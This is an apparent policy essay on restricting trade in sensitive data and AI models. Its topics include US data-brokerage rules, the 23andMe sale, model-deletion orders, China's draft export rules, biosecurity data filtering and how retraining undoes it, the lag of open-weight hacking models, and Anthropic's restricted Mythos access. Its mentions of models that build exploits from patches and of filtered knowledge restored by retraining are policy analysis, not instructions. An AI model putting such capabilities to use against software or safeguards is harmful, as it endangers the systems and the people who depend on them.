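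A ban that protects privacy needs to cover models that can reproduce records, but not others. If the aim is to stop a skill from spreading, the ban has to cover the models that have the skill. Testing for the skill would be more accurate than asking what a model was trained on, but a rule about data applies before anyone has paid for the training and works even when testers don't know what to look for.

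### American rules on selling data

The main American restriction is the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which covers China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as companies and people under their control. The program took effect on 8 April 2025, but the department held back enforcement for 90 days, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Enforcement Under the National Security Division's Data Security Program*. By December, The National Law Review's *The DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) described it as fully in effect.

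The final rule in *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025) applies when an American company's dealings with one of these buyers over twelve months involve data on more than a set number of Americans.

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
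| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers that can be linked to each other, such as a name and a device number | 100,000 people |

The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data. It sets no minimum amount for data related to the government, such as phone locations at listed military sites.

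Above these thresholds, nobody in the United States may knowingly sell the data to such a buyer or license access to it. The rule calls this "data brokerage" but, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, defines the term broadly enough to cover any company that provides the data as part of a commercial deal. Agreements with vendors, employees and investors remain legal if the company follows the government's security requirements, except those that give access to bulk genomes or similar molecular data. The brokerage ban probably doesn't cover a scientist who posts a dataset online for free, so in this respect the rule is closer to a ban on sales than a ban on transfers.

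The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) applies the rule to an AI model in an example. The American subsidiary of a company from one of the six countries trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The chatbot can reproduce the records when prompted. This is a prohibited sale of data because the subsidiary knew or should have known that subscribers could extract the records.

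According to the same example, a licence to use a chatbot does not necessarily give access to the data it was trained on. Under this rule, an American company could apparently train a model on a million genomes and sell it to a Chinese firm, provided that nobody could extract the genomes. That limit makes sense if the concern is privacy or blackmail. But the US Department of Justice wrote the rule to implement Executive Order 14117, which also warned that rival countries could use bulk data to develop better AI. If they could buy a finished model, they would not have to develop it themselves.

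Congress passed a separate law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, in April 2024. It bars data brokers from providing sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies under their control. The Act sets no minimum quantity, so the ban covers even a single medical record. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces it.

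However, the Act counts a company as a broker only if it supplies data that it did not collect directly from the people concerned, so a clinic that sells its own patients' records is not a broker. The Act also exempts companies whose product is something other than the data or access to it, and this exemption probably covers a company that sells a model. Neither law addresses dangerous biology, because the Act protects information about individuals and the Justice Department's definition of human molecular data excludes data on pathogens.

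### The sale of 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. About 15 million people had sent it their saliva, and their genetic data was its most valuable asset. American medical privacy law did not protect the data, because it covers hospitals and insurers but not companies that sell tests directly to consumers.

The drug company Regeneron won an auction in May with a bid of $256 million. The court then allowed a final round of bidding, which TTAM Research Institute won with $305 million. TTAM is a non-profit set up by Anne Wojcicki, who had co-founded 23andMe and run it for most of its history. The price, which also covered the rest of the business, works out at about $20 a customer.

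More than two dozen states sued to stop 23andMe from selling genetic data without each customer's consent. Under the deal, 23andMe moved its assets into a new subsidiary, which TTAM then bought. On paper, the data stayed with the same company and only the owner changed, which helped the deal get past state laws on transferring genetic data to third parties. The judge approved the sale in June, and it closed in July. A law against selling data, like one against selling weights, can therefore fail if the buyer can acquire the company that holds them.

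TTAM promised to keep 23andMe's privacy policies, let customers delete their data, and, in any later bankruptcy, transfer the data only to an American buyer that accepted the same terms. By June about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data. The Justice Department's rule would have stopped a sale to a Chinese company in any case, since the database was far above the threshold of 100 genomes. The 2024 Act probably would not have, because 23andMe had collected the data from its own customers.

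These protections apply to the records. 23andMe had already licensed data to the drug company GSK, which paid $20 million in 2023 for a further year of access. 23andMe's consent form warned customers that withdrawing from research would not undo studies that had already used their data. Likewise, if TTAM trains a model to predict who will develop Parkinson's disease, a customer who later deletes their file will not change the model.

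Whether the ban covers models may not matter much to most customers. A model that has learned from the data of 15 million people how certain genes affect Parkinson's disease reveals almost nothing about any one of them, and it could help patients. A customer who fears exposure should care mainly about whether the model can reproduce individual records. But a customer who objects to a company profiting from their genes has the same reason to object to the sale of the model as to the sale of the database.

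### Orders to delete models

American regulators have sometimes made companies destroy models as well as data. The FTC issued its first such order in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceived Facebook users to collect their data. The order required the firm, which had already gone bankrupt, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

The case of Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, comes closer to the question of data bans. The company took millions of faces from its users' photographs, trained facial recognition software on them and sold the software to businesses. It did not give those businesses the photographs, so a ban on selling the photographs would not have covered these sales. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum delete the models it had built from users' pictures.

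Later orders followed the same pattern. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC told the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its facial recognition models and to direct outside companies that had received them to do the same.

These orders all punished companies for obtaining or using data improperly. None established that a model is unlawful because its training data is too sensitive to sell. But a legislature could easily include the same remedy in a ban on selling data, so that anyone who bought banned data would lose the models they trained on it. Otherwise a buyer could train a model, surrender the dataset when caught, and keep most of what it had paid for.

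Deletion is a reasonable remedy for a small model built for one purpose, but a much harsher one for a general model that cost $500 million to train and learned from a few thousand forbidden records among trillions of words. A court would be reluctant to order deletion in that case, and a company that expected this would have less reason to check its data. In its 2025 settlement with authors over a general model, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy pirated copies of books, but it kept its models.

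It would be better to remove the forbidden records' influence and keep the rest of the model. Researchers call this machine unlearning, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that existing methods often damage the model's other abilities and that attackers can reverse their effects. Deletion orders also don't work on weights that the public has already downloaded. If a ban on selling data is to cover the models trained on it, it has to be enforced before those models are released.

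### China's rules on what a model learned from

According to Akin, China's draft export rules of October 2026 would ban the export of large models trained on "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data". China's Data Security Law defines core data as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy, major aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a wider category, which China's internet regulator defines as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times.

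These entries can apply even if the data never leaves China. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the example of a company that trains a model on important data in China and then delivers the weights to a foreign customer. The company exports no records but may still need a licence to export the model. If officials had classed the records as important data, a Chinese version of the broker with a million health records could not avoid the rules by selling a model instead.

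The draft makes two exceptions for important data. A model needs no licence under this entry if the data was lawfully available to the public. It also needs none if important data made up no more than 0.1% of what it used in training, but only if the developer meets three further conditions:

- The data did not substantially improve the model's ability to help develop core technology in the field concerned.
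- The developer has taken the necessary security measures.
- The model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that a qualifying model may still need a licence because of its size or ranking. They mention no such exceptions for core data.

A large model could train on a lot of important data under the 0.1% limit. If officials measure the limit in tokens, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens could use 40 billion tokens of important data. The collection of specialist biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to teach models about biological threats contains only about 150 million tokens, so the limit would allow more than 250 times that amount.

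A developer could also dilute the data. Suppose a specialised model is trained on 50 billion tokens, of which 200 million, or 0.4%, are important data. Adding 150 billion tokens of ordinary web pages lowers the important data's share to 0.1%, but the model still learns from all of it.

The conditions therefore matter more than the percentage. The ban on reproducing data protects secrets, much as in the American chatbot example, while the condition about core technology covers skill. The second condition is hard to apply because it requires knowing how much a dataset improved a model. Ideally, a developer would find out by training a second model without the dataset, but nobody will do that for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Officials would probably have to rely on smaller experiments or the developer's word.

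It is also unclear how the rules treat hosted access. The commerce ministry exempts hosted access to models in the licensed group but does not mention the prohibited group, and the entry on core data refers to models "provided as services". A developer that trained a model on core data should probably not assume that it can serve customers abroad.

ChinaTalk classifies the controls on training data, but not the limits on large models, as protection of state security. That may explain why the entry on core data is so strict. A government that wants to keep a map of its power grid secret will want to stop a model from revealing even a small part of it. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* quotes a source who expects China to adopt the rules by the end of the year and later issue guidance on applying them.

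### What a model loses when data is withheld

Extending a ban on selling data to the models trained on it makes sense only if the data makes a real difference to what they can do. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models were identical in design and fairly small, with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained one on unfiltered data. For others, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version of this filter removed about one document in twelve.

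They then tested the models on questions about subjects such as virology and bioterrorism, chosen as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of picking from a list. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology. A more selective version of the filter, which passed suspicious documents to a second program for checking, used less than 1% as much computation as training.

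The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. A few hundred steps of retraining can usually undo the refusals that a finished model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on biology papers related to the threats, which took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, but the models still had not caught up with the unfiltered one. Retraining on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either.

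The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no defence the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with access to the abstracts. They point out that a person who can search for the right paper may not need much help from the model, though this argument is weaker for a model that can read and combine hundreds of papers.

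The experiment measured factual knowledge in small models, so it does not show whether a filtered model with strong reasoning could work out what it had never read. A model could probably work out how to hack, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, and a developer cannot remove that knowledge without ruining the product. Facts about how a particular virus spreads are more specialised and harder to learn from other material. A rule based on training data will probably work better for biology than for hacking, where regulators would do better to test what the model can do.

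### Grading pathogen data by risk

Some biologists want to restrict the small amount of data that would give models the most dangerous skills. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with stricter controls than the one below.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
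| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with records of who used the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species or escape detection | Checks on identity, and physical security keys |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approval of each use, and work inside a secure computing system |
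| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance, and the strictest version of the same system |

They cite experiments with two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2. When the developers left certain viral data out of training, both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Another team, which included some of the same people, later retrained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. The model then became better at predicting these viruses' sequences and at predicting which variants of the Covid virus would evade immunity.

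So the developers' decision to leave the data out could not protect anyone from a user who put it back. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that people should not post such data where "no one can track who downloads it".

At the upper levels, scientists would work in what Bloomfield and colleagues call a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use patient records in this way. Scientists could also use a model trained on highly hazardous data inside the environment, but they could not take its weights away. In effect, the proposal treats the model as another copy of the data, which is reasonable if the danger lies in what can be learned from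 the data.

This could make other models easier to share, because publishing the weights of a general biology model is less worrying if nobody outside the system can get the data needed to add a dangerous skill. A strict rule covering a small amount of data might then replace a looser rule covering many models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that only about 1% of biological data would face extra restrictions.

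Scientists who need that 1% have good reasons to be wary. America's National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, already makes scientists apply to committees for access to human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that these committees can take months, that some decisions seem arbitrary or designed to block unpopular research, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They want an independent board to write clear rules, guaranteed deadlines, and a neutral body to hear appeals. They also want Congress to pay for a shared secure system, because small laboratories could not afford to build their own.

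An outbreak would be the hardest test of the proposal. The essay *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), from the University of Virginia, praises it but asks how it would have worked in early 2020. Scientists in China published the genome of the new virus on 11 January, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. Waiting a month for a committee to meet could have led to a great many deaths.

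Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak. But when the genome appeared, health authorities had confirmed only 41 cases, and somebody would have had to decide whether that was significant. The bare genome would have been at level 1, where a scientist might get access quickly by registering. Measurements of how well the virus attached to human cells, which vaccine designers needed soon afterwards, would have been at level 3 or 4. It would be safer to lift the controls automatically when a new human virus appears and let officials restore them later.

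The levels may also be wrong, because they assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are much more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. If later models can do the same for transmission between humans, restricting the upper levels will achieve little. The controls would have to extend to ordinary viral sequences, which far more scientists use every day.

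The proposal covers only new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. A similar dispute arose in December 2011, when an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government required one of the scientists, Ron Fouchier, to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full. One sample question from O'Brien and colleagues' test is which mutations appeared when bird flu spread through the air between mammals, and a model can learn the answer from papers that anyone can download.

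## Whether bans stop the trade or move it

A ban on the right models and datasets can still achieve little if buyers can get equivalents elsewhere. Alvin Roth thinks most contested markets move underground or abroad rather than disappear.

### Heroin and hired killing

In the conversation published by Thought Economics, Roth compares two American bans that the police enforce in much the same way, by locking up the sellers. The ban on hired killing works well because hardly anyone wants to hire a killer and nearly everyone agrees that killers belong in prison. The ban on heroin works badly. Many people want the drug, the prisons are full of dealers and users, and criminals run the trade. The United States also banned alcohol in 1920, got bootlegging and organised crime, and repealed the ban thirteen years later.

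Roth attributes the difference to the structure of the exchange, since a drug deal has a willing buyer and a willing seller, while a murder has an unwilling victim. That can't be the whole explanation, because someone who hires a killer is a willing buyer too. How many people want the exchange and whether bystanders will help to stop it seem to matter more. In 1925, someone who heard that a neighbour was looking for a hitman would probably have called the police, but might have wanted to buy some whisky too on hearing that the neighbour had found it.

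Police who seize half the heroin shipments reduce the amount people take, because users consume the drug and dealers have to keep supplying it. Seizing half the copies of a file achieves almost nothing, since people can copy the rest. A ban on publishing model weights therefore has to work before the release, though this is made easier by the small number of developers police have to watch.

Among AI goods, generators of child abuse images are the closest to contract killing, because few people want them and almost nobody defends them. Weights that could help someone design a pathogen are fairly close too, since very few people want to start a pandemic, and scientists with a good reason to use such a model might accept using it on somebody else's servers. But a country can withstand a few contract killings a year and might not withstand one engineered pandemic, so a ban on these weights might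 have to work better than the ban on contract killing does.

It is harder to say whether bans on nudification apps stop the trade or move it. The bans probably have wide support, but websites abroad will continue to serve some customers. Casual use should still fall if app stores and advertisers drop the apps. Demand is stronger for models that attack software, and more of it is legitimate, because criminals can make money with them and every security team also has a use for them.

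Cheap general-purpose models most resemble alcohol in 1920. Many businesses use them every day and see nothing wrong with it, as the industry letters of July 2026 showed, so a ban on these models would have to work without the help of bystanders.

### How a restricted model comes back

Hacking models provide the best evidence so far, because others have had time to respond since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. A security firm or a criminal without access could look for a foreign equivalent, wait for someone to publish comparable weights, or use a model distilled from an American model's answers.

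A foreign equivalent appeared in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both on a test of turning flaws into attacks. American restrictions on Z.ai had not prevented this. A House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese models (2026) notes that the company was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign firms that Americans may not supply without a licence.

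Foreign suppliers do not always serve everyone, though. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

That restriction had ended by the middle of September, when anyone could download the weights. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived five months after its announcement. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open weights look alarming, but the American government's testers also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far.

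Distillation can supply either kind of substitute for much less than it costs to develop the same abilities from scratch. It needs only a hosted model's answers, so a ban on handing over weights doesn't prevent it, though limiting access to a short list of approved customers restricts it.

Legislators can't simply ban distillation. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) points out that many American companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The complaint is about distilling somebody else's model without permission. In September three American security agencies warned that Chinese companies were doing this on a large scale, according to Yeni Şafak.

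Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress came from distillation, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese developers deny relying on it. It is unclear whether Z.ai used it for GLM-5.3. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and it bars Chinese-controlled companies from all its models. Z.ai may have distilled other American models, or its engineers may have developed GLM-5.3's capabilities themselves. If they did, stopping distillation would have delayed the model very little.

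### How far behind the substitutes are

A ban has some effect until a substitute arrives, even if one always does. Researchers measure this delay as the time since a closed model first performed as well as today's best open-weight model.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The top open-weight model on their index, GLM-5.3, got a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag is somewhat longer than Anthropic's five months, probably because the index combines many tests, while Anthropic looked at the ability to build complete attacks.

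*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI did not try to tune the open-weight models for the tests, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

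The lag in general ability is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the time from the first day customers could use a closed model to the day the weights of an open model with the same score became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases fall in the same range, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

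*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a similar average lag for the first months of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes unintentionally.

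A lag in scores can also overstate the protection, because an attacker with a cheaper model can afford more attempts. In November the testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED report. An OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. The gap was wider on the harder network, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. But an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

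Tom's Hardware reports estimates that Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. How long a ban on weights delays competitors could therefore depend on controls on what goes into a model, such as chips and the outputs of other models.

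### The American dispute over Chinese models

Most of the political argument in the United States is about a different restriction, a ban on using Chinese open-weight models that are already public. Such a ban would affect many people. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of the tokens in American requests on OpenRouter in August 2026.

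That figure is only a rough guide to the whole market. OpenRouter's records omit companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines, so the true share could be higher. They also omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as many large customers probably do, so it could be lower.

Price accounts for much of the demand for Chinese models. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, though it says most of its AI work runs on American models. Anysphere built the coding model in Cursor on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times.

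#### From Hawley's bill to the House report

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed one of the broadest bans in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1. His bill would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China, and its wording seemed to cover Americans who downloaded DeepSeek's weights. Congress has not passed it.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". On 21 July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration supported open models but could impose sanctions on foreign developers that had stolen from American ones.

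Sanctions would probably reduce Moonshot's income more than they would reduce the use of its models. They could stop Americans from paying the company for hosted access, or for the separate agreements that some Chinese licences now require of large commercial users, but anyone who had already downloaded the model weights would still have them.

In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder plan, which would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. It was unclear whether the idea had much support in the administration. Disclosure would at least test Roth's condition about public backing. If customers read the notice and keep booking rooms, few people would probably be willing to help enforce a ban on the same models.

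The Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation on 20 November. They compare Chinese models with the telecoms equipment that small American carriers kept buying from Huawei and ZTE after a 2012 warning, because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. About 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face start from Qwen, according to National Law Review.

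The chairmen have better evidence of dependence than of harm. The investigation did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three companies it examined. Uren calls the discussion of specific risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could have dangers that ordinary tests might miss. The chairmen do describe one serious misuse, though forbidding Airbnb to use Qwen would not have prevented it. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

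The investigation led to twelve recommendations. Some would ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A government can enforce a ban on its own purchases fairly easily. Other recommendations would make models traceable, with a standard for recording where a model came from and a list of the AI components in each product. The chairmen also want closer scrutiny of American companies that sell training data to Chinese developers. Most private companies could still use Chinese models.

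The recommendation Uren favours most is a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. Demand will not go away, so giving buyers another supplier is probably more realistic than asking them to pay 30 times as much. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill with a similar aim moved forward in September. Such a programme would address the worry about dependence on China but would not prevent misuse, because criminals can download American models as easily as Chinese ones.

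By early December, very little of this had become binding.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Ban on importing Chinese AI (Hawley's bill) | Introduced in January 2025, not passed |
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies' systems | In force, under an order made public in October 2026 |
| Sanctions on Chinese developers over distillation | Threatened in July 2026, but none by the time of the November report |
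| Duty to disclose use of Chinese models | Under discussion |
| The House chairmen's ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Recommended on 20 November 2026, not enacted |
| The House chairmen's American open-weight programme | Recommended on 20 November 2026, not enacted |

Some companies are reacting anyway. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, develops its own models, so Anysphere has an easier alternative than most start-ups.

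### What a delay is worth

If substitutes arrive within months, the case for banning the release of dangerous weights depends on what happens in the meantime. A simple calculation with invented figures shows which factors matter.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that attacks software. Publication would be worth $50 million a month more to honest users than hosted access, and would let criminals do $100 million of damage a month. The government bans the release and spends $20 million enforcing the ban. Some months later, a foreign developer publishes an equally good model, and the ban has no further effect.

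The ban prevents only part of the damage that criminals would have done before a substitute appeared. Some give up, go to prison for something else or lose their chance, but others wait for the substitute and do the same damage a few months late. Let *L* be the number of months until the substitute appears, *H* the monthly damage without the ban, *B* the monthly benefit of the trade that the ban stops, *F* the cost of enforcement and *w* the share of the damage that comes from criminals who wait. The net gain from the ban is *L* × (*H*(1 − *w*) − *B*) − *F*.

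| Share of damage from criminals who wait | Substitute after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$130 million | +$280 million | +$580 million |
| A quarter | +$55 million | +$130 million | +$280 million |
| Half | −$20 million | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Three-quarters | −$95 million | −$170 million | −$320 million |

A longer lag before a substitute appears helps only if the ban prevents more damage each month than it costs honest users. When three-quarters of the damage comes from criminals who wait for the substitute, each extra month costs honest users $50 million and prevents only $25 million of damage, so a longer lag makes the result worse. Criminals who do just as much damage with an older model count the same way as those who wait, because the ban doesn't stop them either.

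The size of the possible harm matters even more. A model that helps design pathogens might cause $1 billion of expected damage a month if its weights were traded. A six-month ban would then be worthwhile unless about 95% of the damage came from people who would wait out the ban. If the expected damage were only $5 million a month, the ban would cost $290 million more than it saved, even if nobody waited. Most of the Chinese models that American companies use for customer service and coding are presumably much closer to the second case.

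The calculation leaves out two benefits of a ban. It gives no value to delay, although six more months without a pandemic would be worth a lot. It also covers only one model, whereas a government that restricted each new generation of models could keep criminals several months behind the best defenders for as long as the policy lasted.

A ban also gives foreign suppliers customers who would otherwise have used the American product, as the export controls on encryption did. If the extra income helps those suppliers catch up, their later products will lag behind American ones by less time.

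### Whether defenders use the time

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, Uren (2026) argued that open-weight models had come so close to Mythos Preview that restricting it hardly mattered any more. AISI drew a different conclusion from similar facts, describing the open-weight lag as a short period in which defenders can prepare before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards.

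In the table, the ban was a bad idea at every lag when three-quarters of the damage came from criminals who wait. That changes at longer lags if each month of delay lets defenders make enough extra repairs to stop 10% of the postponed attacks. The ban still loses $27.5 million with a three-month lag, but it breaks even at four months, and at six months it gains $100 million instead of losing $170 million. On these figures, the ban is worth having if the lag is the six to seven months Epoch AI gives for hacking, but not if it is the three months Raschka gives for general ability.

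Repairs count as a benefit of holding back the weights only if they would not have happened otherwise. If the developer published the weights at once, defenders could download them too and would fix some of the same flaws, though perhaps after an attacker had found them.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on what defenders did. It studies the 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview, and compares the flaws they disclosed in their own products with disclosures by Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws that people reported.

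Firms without access may also have gained. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, found fewer in the code that Mythos Preview was already checking. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

The size of the increase depends on the comparison group. Anthropic picked the 13 firms, and Chinese firms are subject to different disclosure rules. The increase is only about 40% when the comparison is with 26 large firms outside China, according to a summary of the study reproduced by Mediafax.

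Mosk also found that the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws did not change, however, so most of the fall could simply reflect the rise in disclosures. If firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4%. If firms disclose 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.6% without any attack being prevented. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks. Still, holding the number steady may be an achievement if attackers' tools were improving.

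Mosk could see when a company issued a repair but not when its customers installed it, and until they do, attackers can still exploit the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

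To judge whether the five months after April were used well, researchers would need to check how many of the computers affected by the flaws Mythos Preview found had been patched by mid-September, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. Software makers could supply much of this data, because many programs report their version when they check for updates. The figures would have to be separated by industry, because waterworks and power stations are much slower to update than browsers.

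Researchers would also need to know which flaws attackers used after September, and whether organisations with early access suffered fewer break-ins than similar ones without it. The South Korean breaches would be a sensible place to start. If the attacker used flaws that already had a fix, the banks had time to protect themselves but did not. If the flaws were previously unknown, a longer delay might have helped, but only if someone had been using a capable model to check the banks' software.

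## Who gains and who loses access when sale is restricted

Defenders benefit from the months before a substitute appears only if they can use the restricted model. In 2026, most couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic chose the first users in April, and the American government overrode Anthropic in June. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access under published rules.

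Fable, the version of each model with stronger safeguards, first went on general sale in June.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos | Who could use Fable |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations (Mythos Preview) | Not yet released |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations invited | Not yet released |
| 9 June | A small number of existing partners (Mythos 5) | General customers (Fable 5) |
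| 12 June | Nobody (Mythos 5) | Nobody |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved American organisations (Mythos 5) | Nobody |
| 1 July | The approved American organisations | General customers |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency confirmed as a user of Mythos 5, but not of the newer Mythos 5.1 | General customers (Fable 5.1) |
| 6 October | Applicants approved for one of three tiers (Mythos 5.1) | General customers |
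| November | Approved applicants (Mythos 5.2) | General customers (Fable 5.2) |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, who would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic invited maintainers of open-source software to apply, but gave no criteria for anyone else. It suggested an independent body might eventually take over such work.

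The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to its model. Officials were concerned about security, but they also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and feared that more users would limit the government's own access. The National Security Agency was already using the model. Capacity is an awkward reason for the government to refuse other customers, because it was competing with them for the same computers.

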